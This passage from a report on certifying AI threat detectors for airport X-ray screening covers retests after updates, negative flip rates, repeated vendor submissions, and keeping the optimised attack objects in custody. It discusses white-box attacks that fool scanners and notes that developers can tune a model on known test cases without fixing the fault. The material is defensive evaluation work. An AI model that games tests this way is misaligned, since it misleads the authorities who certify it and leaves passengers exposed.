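Each limit would fail a detector that the other would pass. Version 5.2 would have passed on the average alone, even though an attacker who found the bad cell would succeed about a quarter of the time. Suppose another detector misses 5% of items with the controls and 15% with the optimised objects in every cell. If tested with enough bags, it would meet the 20% limit in every cell, but its average gain of 10 points would be twice the limit set for the average.

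### After an update

When a vendor retrains the network and submits a new version, an evaluator under TSA's procedure decides whether the change could affect the earlier results and recommends which tests to repeat. Repeat laboratory tests take between one week and two months. For a learned detector, any change to the weights should require a new attack, while a new tray might need only the clean and control scans.

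The laboratory first runs version 5.3 on the stored scans from the 600 bags with optimised objects. This takes little time because nobody has to repack the bags, but the laboratory must have kept the raw measurements in case the new version also changes how the scanner forms the image. Version 5.3 misses 40 items, compared with 57 for version 5.2, but version 5.2 had found 14 of those 40.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such cases negative flips and defines the negative flip rate for N samples as:

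negative flip rate = (number that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

Here the rate is 14 / 600, or 2.3%. Comparing totals would show only the net improvement of 17 items. In image-classification experiments, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found negative flips under attack even when an update had improved robustness overall. An attacker who kept an object that failed against the old version could therefore succeed with it against the new one.

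The old objects aren't enough to test version 5.3, because the laboratory computed them against version 5.2. It computes new ones against version 5.3 and repeats the physical test. The software misses 51 items with the new objects and 39 with the controls, a gain of 2 percentage points in the miss rate, with an upper bound of about 3.8. In 100 new bags for each of the three worst cells, it misses 12, 9 and 8 items. False alarms have not increased, so version 5.3 passes.

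A vendor that keeps resubmitting may eventually pass by luck. If the true miss rate in one cell stays at 20%, the chance of 13 or fewer misses is 4.7% on each attempt, but the chance of getting such a result at least once in five attempts is about 21%. The authority should count the attempts and require more bags each time.

Machines also need checks after installation. For explosives detectors, the National Research Council proposed a second, smaller set of bags that staff could take to airports. With 430 bags instead of the 2,150 in the certification set, the standard error would be about 2.2 times as large. Staff would compare detection rates and also check that the certified machine and the airport machine had classified enough of the same bags correctly. This second check is close to counting negative flips.

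The proposed comparison is weak because the airport machine passes unless the evidence shows that it has become worse. Suppose half of the 430 bags contain simulated explosives and the detection rate has fallen from 90% to 85%. If the two sets of results are independent, the chance that the test will show the drop is slightly less than even. Requiring evidence that the rate has not fallen by more than a stated margin would be safer.

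### Objections and replies

One objection to this protocol is the time it takes. The first test of version 5.2 used 900 bags for the physical results alone. At 15 minutes per bag, packing takes 225 hours, or six weeks for one person. This is within the two weeks to two months that TSA allows for qualification testing, but the test still covers few conditions. Adding three more conditions with two settings each would increase the number of cells from 12 to 96, and packing 50 bags per cell would then take 1,200 hours.

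Using fewer bags would also be unfair to the vendor. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% fails the 20% limit about 12% of the time with 100 bags in a cell, but only about 1% of the time with 200. Digital and simulated tests can save money by showing which conditions to test with bags, but they cannot replace the bags in the final measurement. If an authority can't pay for more cells, it should approve the software only for the conditions the laboratory tested.

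People also disagree about whether to publish the test objects. Publication lets outsiders check the laboratory's work and helps vendors find weaknesses early, but it also helps attackers and lets vendors train on the test. Casper and colleagues note that developers who know about a black-box test can change a model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and the form of the pass rule, give vendors a practice set, and compute new objects for each official test. The National Research Council similarly wanted developers to have simulated explosives so that they could judge their detectors early.

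Few passengers today could probably steal a detector's weights and compute an object from them, and the 10% miss rate with a surrogate is a better guide than 24% to what an outsider could do digitally. The protocol still assumes access to the weights because a certified version may stay in service for years, a leak cannot be undone, and one person with the weights could supply objects to many others. The conveyor trip and the size limits add some realism. An authority that finds the white-box limits too strict could relax them openly, which would be better than asking for a weaker attack and keeping the same limits.

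Even with human review, the test is needed under alarm-only screening, because screeners never see the bags in which the attack has worked. It is also needed when screeners review every image, because nobody has published how often they find an item beside an optimised object. The lane test could measure this by showing screeners every image and comparing the results with those from alarm-only screening.

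A second system adds less protection if it tends to miss the same items as the first. If two systems each miss 10% of items and their misses are independent, only 1% of items get past both. If the second system misses half of the items that the first misses, 5% get past both. Two networks that use the same X-ray image may well share weaknesses, so the tester should design objects to fool both at once. A sensor that measures something else would be harder to fool with the same object, but it helps only with items it can detect.

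### Custody and disclosure

Unlike ordinary test bags, the finished test objects are dangerous because they may fool scanners in use. TSA's rules for threat items are a good starting point for handling them. TSA staff keep an inventory and hide sensitive items from visitors, including vendors. When they ship test bags, they use a traceable carrier and a form that records each change of custody, and a team member watches the loading. At the airport, the items stay in secure storage under the team's control.

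Those rules must also cover the computer files for an optimised object, because anyone with the design could make another one. The laboratory should keep the designs, the attack code and any copies of the weights on computers with no outside connection, and record who opens the files. It should store results under coded names, as TSA recommends for threat-inject data, so that a stolen spreadsheet does not show which object defeats which scanner.

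When a detector fails, the vendor needs enough detail to repair it. But if the laboratory hands over every object, the vendor may fix only those cases, so the laboratory can share some of the failing scans and keep the rest for the retest. The laboratory also has to inform the aviation authority, and through it every country that uses the same version. In our example, airports already using version 5.2 could go back to having screeners examine every image until version 5.3 arrives.

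The public needs less detail. An authority could publish the software version, the date, the attacker's level of access and whether the product passed, without describing the objects or the conditions in which they worked. Even a bare notice of failure would show attackers which scanners to try, so the authority may want to wait until airports have installed the repair. It should set a deadline for publication, because a vendor that can delay the notice indefinitely has less reason to finish the repair.
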